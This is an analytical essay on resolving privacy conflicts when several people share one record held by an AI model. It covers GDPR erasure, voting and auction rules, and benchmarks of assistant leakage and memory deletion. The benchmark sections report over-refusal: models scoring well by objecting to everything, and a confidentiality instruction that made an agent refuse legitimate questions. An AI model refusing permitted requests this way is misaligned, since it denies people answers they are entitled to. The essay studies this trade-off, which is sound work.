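### Whether a model contains personal data

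If a model doesn't contain personal data, Dan has no right under the GDPR to have anything erased from it. European regulators have not always agreed on whether models contain such data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data, because their weights record only statistical relationships between fragments of words. On that view, people's rights apply to what goes into an AI system and what comes out, but not to the model itself.

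The EDPB took a different position in a December 2024 opinion, stating that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data by asking it questions. The assessment must cover all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Unlawfully training a model that is not anonymous can also make its later use unlawful.

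The EDPB's test fits the evidence better, because researchers have repeatedly extracted training text from models. It also rightly puts the burden on the company, which can test its own model, while Dan can't. The EDPB recommends that companies let people report when a model reproduces their data, so that the company can consider unlearning. However, Dan would first have to get the model to mention his epilepsy, which would be awkward, and a failed attempt would prove little.

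If Dan succeeded, the company would have few good options. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator acknowledging that an erasure request may be impossible to honour without retraining or deleting the model. A regulator is unlikely to order either over one message, and would probably accept a filter on the model's answers. Dan has a much stronger case for deleting the note in Ben's account, because it is clearly personal data and the company can find and delete it if somebody tells it where to look.

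## Rules for combining conflicting preferences

A company that has found Ana's message still has to decide what to do with it, because Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan want different things. It chooses whether to show, hide, redact or delete the message based on what each person wants and how much it matters to them. An AI model that serves several people without an explicit rule for such conflicts will still favour someone. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that it may favour whoever words their request most assertively.

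Most research on such rules concerns group photos on social networks, where co-owners disagree about who may see a picture.

### Five rules for one message

Suppose the four people score each outcome by how much they would like it. Hiding means that nobody can open the message, and redacting cuts only the diagnosis. The scores are invented:

| | Show | Hide | Redact | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
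| Ana | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Chloe | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 19 | 14 |

Ben slightly prefers the untouched original because it is better evidence. Dan would accept deletion but would rather not cost Ben his proof. Five common rules give four different results:

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader decides | Whoever posted the record chooses | Delete |
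| Single veto | The holder hides the record if anyone objects to showing it | Hide |
| Majority vote | The outcome with the most votes wins | Show |
| Weighted vote | Some votes count more (here Ana 2, Ben 2, Chloe 1, Dan 4) | Redact |
| Auction | The outcome with the highest total wins, and people who changed the result pay | Redact |

People can game all of these rules. When the uploader decides, a person can gain control by being the one who posts. With photos, that usually favours showing, since people post pictures they want others to see, but here it lets Ana make a promise and then withdraw the evidence.

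The veto hides the message, which is nobody's first choice. It also gives each person something to trade. Ana could offer to withdraw her objection if Ben gives her until September to pay.

Under majority vote, Ben and Chloe win with two votes, against one for deletion and one for redaction. Anyone who can bring in friends or second accounts can change the result. Dan can also do better by voting against his real preference. If he votes for deletion, the vote is tied at two each, and Ana's choice wins if the uploader breaks ties. Dan's score then rises from 0 to 8, but Ben loses his proof, even though Dan didn't mind him keeping it.

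With weighted votes, whoever sets the weights largely decides the outcome. If Dan's vote counted 2 instead of 4, showing would win. In a company, the weights can be based on rank. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes an AI agent that weights each user's preferences by their authority in the organisation, within the limits of a privacy policy. Friends have no ranks, and if the holder asked them how much they cared, each would have a reason to claim the maximum.

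### Making exaggeration expensive

*Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks* (Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci, 2009) proposes an auction that charges people for their influence over a shared photo's privacy setting. It adapts the Clarke tax from economics. Users earn credits by posting photos and by sharing control of them with the people shown. For each photo, the co-owners bid privately on every possible setting, and the setting with the highest total wins. Anyone whose bids changed the result pays a tax equal to the value the others lost because of the change.

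With the scores above as bids, redaction wins with 19 points. Without Dan's bids, showing would have won by 11 to 10, so his bids lowered the others' total by 1 point, and he pays 1. Without Ben's bids, deletion would have won by 14 to 12, so he pays 2. Ana and Chloe did not change the result, so they pay nothing.

To make deletion win, Ana would have to exaggerate, raising her bid for it from 6 to 12. The others would then get 8 points from deletion instead of 18 from redaction, so she would pay the difference of 10. Deletion is worth only 5 points more to her than redaction, so lying would leave her worse off.

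The tax doesn't work against people who cooperate. If Ben and Chloe each bid 20 for showing, showing wins with 40, and neither pays anything because either bid alone would have been enough. Ulusoy and Yolum (2021) make this criticism, warning that the others can override the same person repeatedly. Dan would be an easy target because he has no account and so no credits.

Squicciarini and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it hard to put a number on each setting. They also ruled out blurring or cropping on principle, because it would make a picture less valuable. For Ana's message, that rule would have excluded the outcome with the highest total.

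In *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025), Aydin, Ulusoy and colleagues had 40 people play a similar auction over group pictures against three software players. After a first round of bids, participants saw what the others wanted and could change their minds. Some kept their own choice despite knowing they were in the minority, while others switched sides to protect someone else's privacy. Winners paid their own bids as well as any tax, which gave them a reason to bid low, so the game is a poor test of whether people bid honestly under a true Clarke tax.

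### Estimating who would give way

Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, objected that voting rules treat every dispute alike, whether the photo shows a monument or a drunk friend. They designed a program that estimates who would give way if the co-owners talked it over, and then proposes that result. It considers each possible viewer separately:

1. **Finding conflicts.** Each co-owner chooses who may see the photo. If two of them disagree about a viewer, there is a conflict, and the photo stays unshared until they settle it.
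2. **Sensitivity (*S*).** Each friendship has a strength from 0 to 5. For each of a co-owner's groups of friends, the program finds the weakest friendship that still gets access, then averages these across the groups. A group in which nobody gets access counts as 5. Someone who would show a photo only to their best friends presumably finds it sensitive.
3. **Importance of the viewer (*I*).** This is the gap between the strength of the co-owner's friendship with the viewer and the threshold for the viewer's group. Excluding one close friend from an otherwise open event therefore counts as important, for example because the event is that friend's surprise party.
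4. **Willingness to concede (*W*).** The program calculates *W* = ½ × [(5 − *I*)/(5 + *I*) + (5 − *S*)/(5 + *S*)]. The result lies between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high.
5. **Concessions.** People with high willingness give way to people with low willingness, a rule called "I do not mind". If people with low willingness disagree with each other, those who want to share give way ("I understand"). Everyone else sticks to their choice. If all the co-owners have high willingness, the majority decides, with an extra vote for the uploader in a tie.

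In their example, Bob would show a photo of himself and Alice to both Eve and Frank, and Alice would show it to neither. Among the people to whom Alice gives access, the weakest friendship has a strength of 2, so *S* = 2. Her friendship with Eve has a strength of 1, so *I* = 1, and her willingness *W* is ½ × (4/6 + 3/7), or about 0.55. Her willingness for Frank is lower, at 0.43, because he is a stranger to her, with a strength of 0. Bob's willingness is low for Eve, his best friend, and high for Frank. The program therefore proposes following Bob's preference for Eve, who may see the photo, and Alice's for Frank, who may not.

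To test the method, Such and Criado asked 50 people to imagine themselves in ten photos each. For each photo, participants chose an audience, learned that someone else in the picture disagreed about one viewer, and said whether they would give way. Over the 500 cases, the method matched their answers significantly more often than the three simpler rules. Veto came second, majority vote third, and letting the uploader decide, as most social networks did, came last. The method predicted no concession in 217 cases, "I do not mind" in 172 and "I understand" in 111, and was about equally accurate for each.

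These results support the method as a way to predict what people do, but they don't show that its outcomes are fair. A system that acts on predicted concessions will require the largest concessions from people who concede easily. The photos were also imaginary, and no two participants had to live with a shared result.

People could also game the method through their settings. If someone allows only best friends to see anything, *S* is 5, the second half of the formula is zero, and *W* can never exceed 0.5. The program then always treats them as unwilling and keeps out any viewer they want excluded.

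Later researchers built software agents that argue or bid on behalf of their users. Mosca and Such presented one of them, ELVIRA, in 2021. It takes into account what each co-owner would gain and their moral values. *Implement Collaborative Privacy Management for Shared Data in Social Networks* describes how the agent recommends a sharing policy and gives arguments for it. Ben would probably accept losing half a sentence more readily if he heard a reason.

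However, a reason can reveal what the redaction is meant to protect. According to *PACCART* (2023), which presents a rival agent, ELVIRA assumes that all the agents share the same knowledge, so users cannot keep their reasons private. Another agent, PANOLA, learns to bid in a privacy auction and reveals only its bids. That would be safer for Dan, but Ben would get no explanation.

### What people do about photos

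*Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such, Porter and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 496 Americans who had uploaded a photo that upset somebody and 537 who had been unhappy about a photo that somebody else uploaded. Each described their most recent case. In about 75% of cases, either the uploader removed the photo or nobody did anything. People cropped, blurred or replaced the photo in only 31 of the 1,033 cases, but this settled the dispute every time.

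A larger survey gives a somewhat different picture. Cherubini, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues, in *When Forcing Collaboration is the Most Sensible Choice*, questioned 1,792 adults chosen to represent American internet users:

| | Such and colleagues, uploaders | Such and colleagues, co-owners | Cherubini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the photo | 42% | 24% | 53% |
| Did nothing | 28% | 56% | 10.5% |
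| Something else | 30% | 20% | About 36% |

Deletion is common in both surveys, but inaction is much rarer in Cherubini and colleagues' survey. One likely reason is that its answers, such as apologising or resolving not to repeat the mistake, come mostly from people who had shared the photo, whereas Such and colleagues also heard from people who had kept their unhappiness to themselves. The difference is smaller, but remains, when only uploaders are compared.

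Compromise may have been rare partly because social networks offered a delete button but usually no way to blur one face. Cherubini and colleagues showed their respondents storyboards of possible designs, including the face-blurring system ConsenShare, a similar design, and one that applies the strictest setting anyone chooses. On a scale from 1 to 7, people imagining themselves as uploaders rated all three about 4.7 on average, only a little above neutral. They apparently saw little difference between control over one's own face and a veto over the whole picture, though they had used neither.

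### Hiding and deleting

These rules and studies are about who may see something. People can usually revisit that decision if they have kept the photo private, but nobody can reverse a deletion.

A veto on sharing protects the people a record would expose, while a veto on deletion protects the people who rely on it. If anyone can stop the holder from sharing Ana's message, Dan is protected. Letting anyone block its deletion protects Ben but leaves Dan's diagnosis in place unless the holder can redact it. A company that promises its users a veto therefore needs to specify which actions they can veto.

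Adding up scores also works badly for deletion, because scores describe what people want today. Suppose the holder can't redact the message. Deletion then wins the auction with 14 points, against 11 each for showing and hiding. In June, Ana fails to pay, and Ben's score for seeing the message rises from 8 to 20. Showing would now win with 23, but the holder has already deleted the message. If it had hidden the message instead, it could have run the auction again.

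Hiding scores 3 points less than deletion until June, and 9 points more afterwards if Ana defaults. If the periods before and after June count equally, hiding is better only if the chance of default is above one in three. An auction would therefore delete the proof of a loan to a fairly reliable friend, partly because it counts Ana's wish to be rid of the evidence as a benefit like any other. This is a good reason not to use auctions to decide about promises.

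Such and Criado's method infers how much people care from their friendships and their choice of audience, but neither shows that Ben would need the proof more after falling out with Ana.

The survey evidence in favour of deletion also applies less to Ana's message than it seems to. Such and colleagues found that the dispute was settled in all 338 cases where the photo was removed. But an uploader who takes a picture off Facebook usually still has it on their phone, so most of those removals were closer to hiding than deletion. Ben would lose much more than those uploaders did if the only copy of a promise were deleted.

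### When nobody answers

Most of the systems restrict sharing by default. Such and Criado's program keeps a disputed photo private, and Squicciarini and colleagues let only the co-owners see it while the bidding is open. ConsenShare treats silence as refusal.

Such and colleagues' survey suggests that silence is weak evidence of consent. Of the co-owners who were unhappy about a photo, 53% never complained, and about a third of these said they didn't want to upset anyone. Among those who kept quiet, 64% considered the conflict unresolved.

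Silence is also weak evidence of refusal. In the same survey, 42% of co-owners had been happy at least five times in the past two months that someone shared a photo of them, and only 3% had been unhappy that often. Treating silence as refusal would block many pictures that nobody minds. It still seems the better default for sensitive material, where a wrong guess can do lasting harm, but it is excessive for a photo of a monument.

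In *Multiparty Privacy in Social Media*, Such and Criado suggest that when co-owners of a photo can't agree, each could at least have their own face blurred, although acquaintances may still recognise them. A similar default would suit the half of Ana's message that concerns Dan.

When someone doesn't answer a deletion request, it is unfair to treat their silence as either agreement or refusal. If silence counts as agreement, Ana can have Ben's proof deleted while he is on holiday. If it counts as refusal, Chloe could block the deletion for good by abandoning her account. A fairer default would be to hide the message at once, notify the people who may need it, and delete it after a deadline unless someone objects. The deadline should depend on why someone might need the record. For the loan, it should fall some time after June, when Ben will know whether Ana has paid.

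Nobody has asked Dan anything, so his silence is not evidence of what he wants, and the holder should assume that he would want the diagnosis deleted. Hiding it for months would be worse than deleting it, because a thief could steal the hidden copy or a court could order the holder to hand it over. The deadline for deleting it could be a few days, since neither Ben nor Chloe needs it.

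## How an AI system should decide between conflicting requests

Hiding Ana's promise until June and deleting Dan's diagnosis within days would be a fair default, but only if Ben's assistant can apply it. To do that, it has to notice that a note concerns several people, work out which words concern whom, and know what each person may see. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, mostly with invented people.

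### How well models handle other people's information

Most models tested in *IDP-Bench*, by Hussain and colleagues, recognised shared data but did worse at naming the other people concerned. The models also judged whether sharing was appropriate in 97 scenarios. Each scenario had six sentences about somebody with access to joint data, such as a group photo or a contact list, and a vague instruction to share something. The researchers held back a seventh sentence stating what sharing would reveal about the others. The two largest Qwen models correctly called the sharing inappropriate 91% to 96% of the time.

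However, this question had the same flaw as the one about shared data. Every scenario described sharing that breaks a privacy norm, so a model that objects to everything would score 100%. The same two Qwen models named the other people affected in only 61% to 73% of cases, so in at least one case in six they objected without being able to say whom the sharing would expose. An assistant can refuse a request without knowing this, but to cut Dan's half out of a note and leave Ben's, it must know which half is which.

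The test used older models and consisted only of questions. Hussain and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' answers about privacy did not reliably predict what they did when carrying out a user's instructions.

*GATEMEM* (2026) comes closer to real use, because its models had to deal with people who share one assistant at a hospital, office, university or home. It consists of 91 invented histories, each with about 223 messages and events and 13 people on average. The assistant reads a history in order, and at 2,218 points in all, one of the people puts a question to it. Some questions are legitimate, some ask for more than the person may know, and some try to recover a fact that somebody has asked the assistant to forget. The score combines the three:

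score = *U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*)

*U* is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answers fully, *A* is the share of overreaching questions that extract protected information, and *F* is the share of attempts to recover deleted facts that succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given the whole history, scored 91.4%, 10.4% and 2.3% in the medical setting, for a combined score of 0.914 × (1 − 0.104) × (1 − 0.023) = 0.800. The published score is 80.1, which matches the unrounded shares (192 of 210 questions, 20 of 192 and 4 of 177).

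Multiplying the scores means an assistant cannot make up for leaks by being helpful. In the office setting, the same model answered almost as many legitimate questions but leaked information in response to a third of the overreaching ones, and its score fell to 56.5. In the household setting, which most resembles a chat among friends, it scored 54.0, and the best system tested scored 68.5. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these figures may understate what current assistants can do.

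An analysis of failures in the medical setting, using a smaller model, found that more leaks came from people with a partial claim to the information than from blunt requests. A relative, for example, may know when a patient's appointment is but not what the tests found. Most people in a shared record are in a similar position. Chloe may know from Ana that Ben lent Ana money, but that doesn't entitle her to see what else Ben's assistant has noted about Ana.

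*GATEMEM* has a large gap in how it handles conflicts over deletion. After any deletion request, it counts a response as correct only if the assistant says it has no memory of the fact. The quality checks described in the paper and its appendix cover whether the fact appeared, whether somebody explicitly asked for its deletion and whether the attempts to recover it came later, but not whether the person who asked had any right to have it deleted. An assistant that let Ana delete her promise would therefore earn full marks for telling Ben in June that it remembers no loan.

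Stricter instructions help less than one might hope. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) generated 40 conversations in which two invented people share a virtual room with an AI agent. Each person's profile contained eight facts, four of which came up in the conversation. When one person asked about the other and the agent had both profiles, the open model qwen3.6 used a fact that the other person had never mentioned in 45.3% of its answers. The model never confused the two people, so mixing up whose facts were whose does not explain this.

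The researchers then added one of two instructions:

| Instruction to the agent | Disclosed a fact the person had not mentioned | Answered a question about a fact already mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Use only what a person has said aloud | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Profiles are confidential, so say you don't know | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The strict instruction nearly stopped the disclosures, but it also made the agent refuse 22 questions that it had previously answered from what everyone in the room had heard. The milder one halved the disclosures, and the drop in answers was small enough to be chance. These results come from one fairly small model and about 120 questions, but *GATEMEM* shows a similar trade-off. When GPT-5.4 searched its memory through a filter that considered who was asking, leaks in the medical setting fell from 25.0% to 10.9%, but full answers to legitimate questions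 also fell, from 64.8% to 37.1%.

An assistant can also reveal a secret without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five recent models write routine replies for users whose stored memories pointed to a sensitive condition, religion or money problem. A reply that asks a hotel for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, for example, strongly suggests diabetes. When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases. But a second model that read only the replies, and had three guesses, identified it in 16% to 25% of cases beyond what it could guess without the sensitive memories. This measure is deliberately harsh, because a case counted as a leak if any one of five replies gave the fact away, but a recipient needs only one correct guess to learn the secret.

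### What developers tell their models

The developers' published rules deal with other people's information mostly in general terms. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its assistant Claude should behave, distinguishes Claude's "principals" (Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the users) from everyone else. If Ben's assistant were Claude, Ben would be a principal, while Ana, Chloe and Dan would not. Claude should still care about the wellbeing of others. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests. That is a good rule for a negotiator, but it would make Claude a poor judge between Ben and Ana, because Claude would be working for Ben.

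The constitution also tells Claude to treat instructions inside shared material as information, not commands. If Ben pastes in a thread where Ana wrote "please delete this everywhere", Claude should take her wish into account but need not obey it. This seems right, since otherwise anybody could wipe Ben's notes by sending him a message. But Ana's wish has no effect unless Claude tells Ben about it and Ben agrees.

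A third rule is that Claude can be less wary of unverified text attributed to Anthropic or a business when it calls for more caution than when it calls for less. By the same reasoning, an assistant could hide a note at the request of someone whose identity it can't check. This reasoning doesn't extend to deletion, which looks cautious but can seriously harm another person who relies on the record.

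OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), commits OpenAI to "safeguarding individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI". OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern subjects such as teenagers and false premises.

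Both companies also have rules for when a stranger asks about someone. OpenAI trains its models to reject requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is online. Anthropic says in an archived notice that it trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training material, and that its principles particularly protect people who aren't public figures. These rules would help Dan if a stranger asked a chatbot about his health, but his problem is a note that his sister's friend keeps, and the friend is the person most likely to ask about it.

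Requests to forget are mostly handled through account settings, which only the account holder can use. The account holder's choices can also let a company collect data about other people. For example, according to its European privacy policy, OpenAI identifies which of a user's contacts use its services when the user chooses to connect them. Published rules are also only evidence of what a company intends, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

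### Four possible policies

Letting the account holder decide is the simplest policy, and there is a good case for it. Ben has already logged in, so the company doesn't need to check strangers' identities or have staff read his notes. People are free to write down what their friends tell them, and few would want a notebook that other people could edit. An assistant that acts for one person is also easier to trust than one with divided loyalties. The policy fails when the notes can harm somebody who has no access to them. Dan has to find out that there is a note and then rely entirely on Ben's goodwill.

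The opposite policy lets anyone described in a record have it removed. This suits health information, intimate photos and anything else that could hurt the person described much more than its loss would hurt the person who holds it. It is also close to the right Dan has under European law, and he would not have to explain himself to a friend of his sister's. But if the policy applied to every record, borrowers could delete the records of their debts, and people who send threats could delete the evidence.

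A third possibility is for the assistant to follow the norms of the setting in which each piece of information was shared, as Nissenbaum's theory suggests. This gives the most sensible result for Ana's message, because the assistant removes the diagnosis and keeps the promise without asking anyone. The instruction to use only what people had said aloud was a crude norm of this kind, and it preserved far more legitimate answers than blanket confidentiality did. But the assistant has to know the setting, and it often sees only a pasted fragment. Some families and friends also have their own customs, and a model trained on many people's text will tend to apply the most common ones instead.

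Finally, the system can freeze the record and refer the dispute to a person. Freezing is reversible, and a person can ask questions, notice that something is wrong and be held accountable for the decision. This policy works best for real conflicts over something valuable, such as the only proof of a debt. It works poorly for a diagnosis that nobody needs, because the hidden copy would stay in storage while the case awaited review. The reviewers would also have to read private notes, and a service with hundreds of millions of users could not afford to have them check every mention of a friend.

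| Policy | Dan's diagnosis | Ana's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder decides | Stays unless Ben removes it | Stays unless Ben removes it |
| Anyone described may remove | Goes if Dan asks | Goes if Ana asks |
| Norms of the setting | Goes | Stays |
| Freeze and refer | Hidden until a reviewer decides | Hidden until a reviewer decides |

### A procedure for Ana's message

Each policy suits some records and not others, so it makes sense to combine them. The procedure below is an original proposal based on the evidence so far. No company or regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

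Suppose that in April Ana regrets her message and tells Dan what she wrote. Dan asks the company behind Ben's assistant to delete anything it holds about his health, and names Ben's account. Ana asks the company to delete everything about her loan.

1. Establish standing. The company first checks who is entitled to a hearing. The note describes Ana, Ben and Dan, and Ben also keeps it. Chloe has standing in a dispute about the thread, but not about Ben's private summary, which doesn't describe her and which she has never seen. Standing only means that the company must consider a request. How much proof of identity it demands should depend on the remedy, with less for hiding a note than for deleting something that Ben relies on.

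2. Split the record. The assistant separates the words about Dan's health from the words about the loan. Dan has the main claim to the first part, and Ana and Ben have equal claims to the second. Because models still miss people, an unnamed "my brother" should count as somebody with a claim. Cutting out the word "epilepsy" is not enough either. When Huang and colleagues removed the names of conditions from the stored records but left the other details, the second model's first guess from GPT-6.1 Sol's replies was right almost as often as before (20.6% against 21.0%). If the note also mentions Dan's neurologist, that has to go too.

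3. Check legal duties. Some duties require deletion and others forbid it. In the EU, the rules on health data favour Dan's request, and Ben's possible legal claim is the company's best reason to refuse Ana's. If a court had ordered the company to preserve the note, it would have to move the whole note, including the diagnosis, to a store that the assistant cannot read. Lawyers should write these rules in advance, and a member of staff should make any decision to refuse.

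4. Restrict the record while it is undecided. Nobody has a good reason to keep the diagnosis, so there is nothing to wait for. While the company considers the loan sentence, the assistant stops using it in anything it writes to other people, and the company stops using it for purposes of its own. Ben can still open it. If the company hid it from him as well and the decision took until July, he would lose it just when he needed it.

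5. Choose the mildest remedy that satisfies the claim. From mildest to strongest, the company can stop using a note, hide it, add a correction, redact it or delete it. Hiding is too weak for Dan, but redaction gives him what he asked for and costs Ben almost nothing. The remedy for Ana depends on whether Ben still has her original message. If he does, the summary adds little as evidence, so the company can offer him a copy for his own device and then delete the loan sentence from its servers. Ana gets the company out of her finances, and Ben loses little more than a reminder. If he has lost the message, the company keeps the sentence under restriction until Ana has paid or it is too late for him to sue.

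6. Carry the decision into derived data. The assistant's profile of Ben, its search index, the pasted thread and any calendar entry based on the note all need the same treatment, which is hard to achieve, as the experiments with deleted memories showed. It is only feasible if the assistant recorded where each item came from. Ding and colleagues include this among six properties that they would check for everything an assistant stores, along with who may use the item and whether its effects can be undone. To stop the diagnosis from coming back when the assistant rereads the thread, the company could forbid it to save other people's health details in Ben's account. A general rule like this does not have to name Dan.

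7. Give notice and allow an appeal. Dan gets a neutral reply that doesn't confirm what the company held. Ben learns that the assistant has removed part of a note because it contained somebody else's private information. Ana and Ben each receive the decision about the loan sentence with reasons, and either can ask for a person to review it before the company deletes anything. Thirty days would be a reasonable period. The diagnosis needs no such delay, since Ben has no claim to get it back.

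### Where the procedure could fail

The most obvious danger is a false claim, because the company cannot easily check that the man who writes to it is Ana's brother. The invented scores from the vote on Ana's message give a rough idea of how much proof to ask for. Redaction scored 9 points for Dan and minus 1 each for Ben and Chloe. If *p* is the chance that the claim is genuine, redaction does more good than harm when 9*p* is greater than 2, so a chance above about 22% is enough. Deleting the whole message scored 6 for Ana, minus 8 for Ben and minus 3 for Chloe, so on these figures no amount of proof would justify it. The company can therefore accept fairly weak evidence when it redacts something that nobody needs.

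A genuine deletion request can be more dangerous than a false one. Suppose a man who has threatened his former partner asks the company behind her AI assistant to delete her notes of his threats. He has standing because the notes are about him, and the company can't split the record between them because every threat concerns both. The company should refuse because she may need the notes for a legal claim. But European law normally entitles him to the reasons for a refusal, and he could learn from them that she is collecting evidence. The company could give its reasons in general terms, without confirming what it holds, but he may still guess.

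The procedure also assumes that people are free to say what they want. Ana may drop her request because she owes Ben money and doesn't want to annoy him, and the seven steps would not reveal that. In a home, the person who pays for the assistant may control everybody else's notes. At work, the employer may be the business that deploys the assistant. Under Anthropic's constitution, such a business normally gets more trust than its users, although users keep some protections that it can't remove. Giving people standing because a record describes them, rather than because they own the account, corrects part of this imbalance. But the notice in the last step can make it worse by alerting a controlling partner to a deletion request. The company should leave that notice out when the requester reports a risk, just as the Irish regulator lets organisations withhold data that could put somebody in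 danger.

Consulting other people also reveals information to them. When the company asks Ben whether he still has Ana's original message, he will realise that she has complained about the note. This reveals little, because he already knows about the loan, but Ana should know about it beforehand and be able to withdraw her complaint. The company has no reason to consult Ben about the diagnosis, but the message is still on his phone, so he can probably work out from the notice that Dan knows what Ana wrote. The company could make the notice vaguer or drop it, but without a notice the assistant would be changing Ben's notes without telling him. Because Ben has no claim to keep the diagnosis, a vague notice seems the better compromise.

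Another reasonable objection is that an assistant should not judge between people at all. It works for one of them, it makes mistakes that nobody notices, and a company running the same model in millions of accounts would impose its idea of fairness on millions of friendships. People settle most of these matters by talking to each other, and Ana could ask Ben to delete the note.

She should try that first, and usually it will be enough. But an assistant that refuses to judge still favours the person whose account holds the note. It already made a choice when it wrote down Dan's diagnosis without being asked. The procedure also requires less judgment from the assistant than it may seem to. The assistant finds the people in a note, splits it and restricts its use, all of which a person can reverse. Staff make the contested, irreversible decisions, and they need to see only the disputed sentence.

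This division of labour depends on how reliably the assistant can do its part, and existing tests can't measure that. A better test would have Ana, Ben, Dan and a stranger each make the same deletion request, with a different correct response for each. It would also need cases where keeping or sharing the information is right, so that a model couldn't score well by always refusing. *GATEMEM* already has the shared histories, roles and deletion requests, so it would be a natural place to start.
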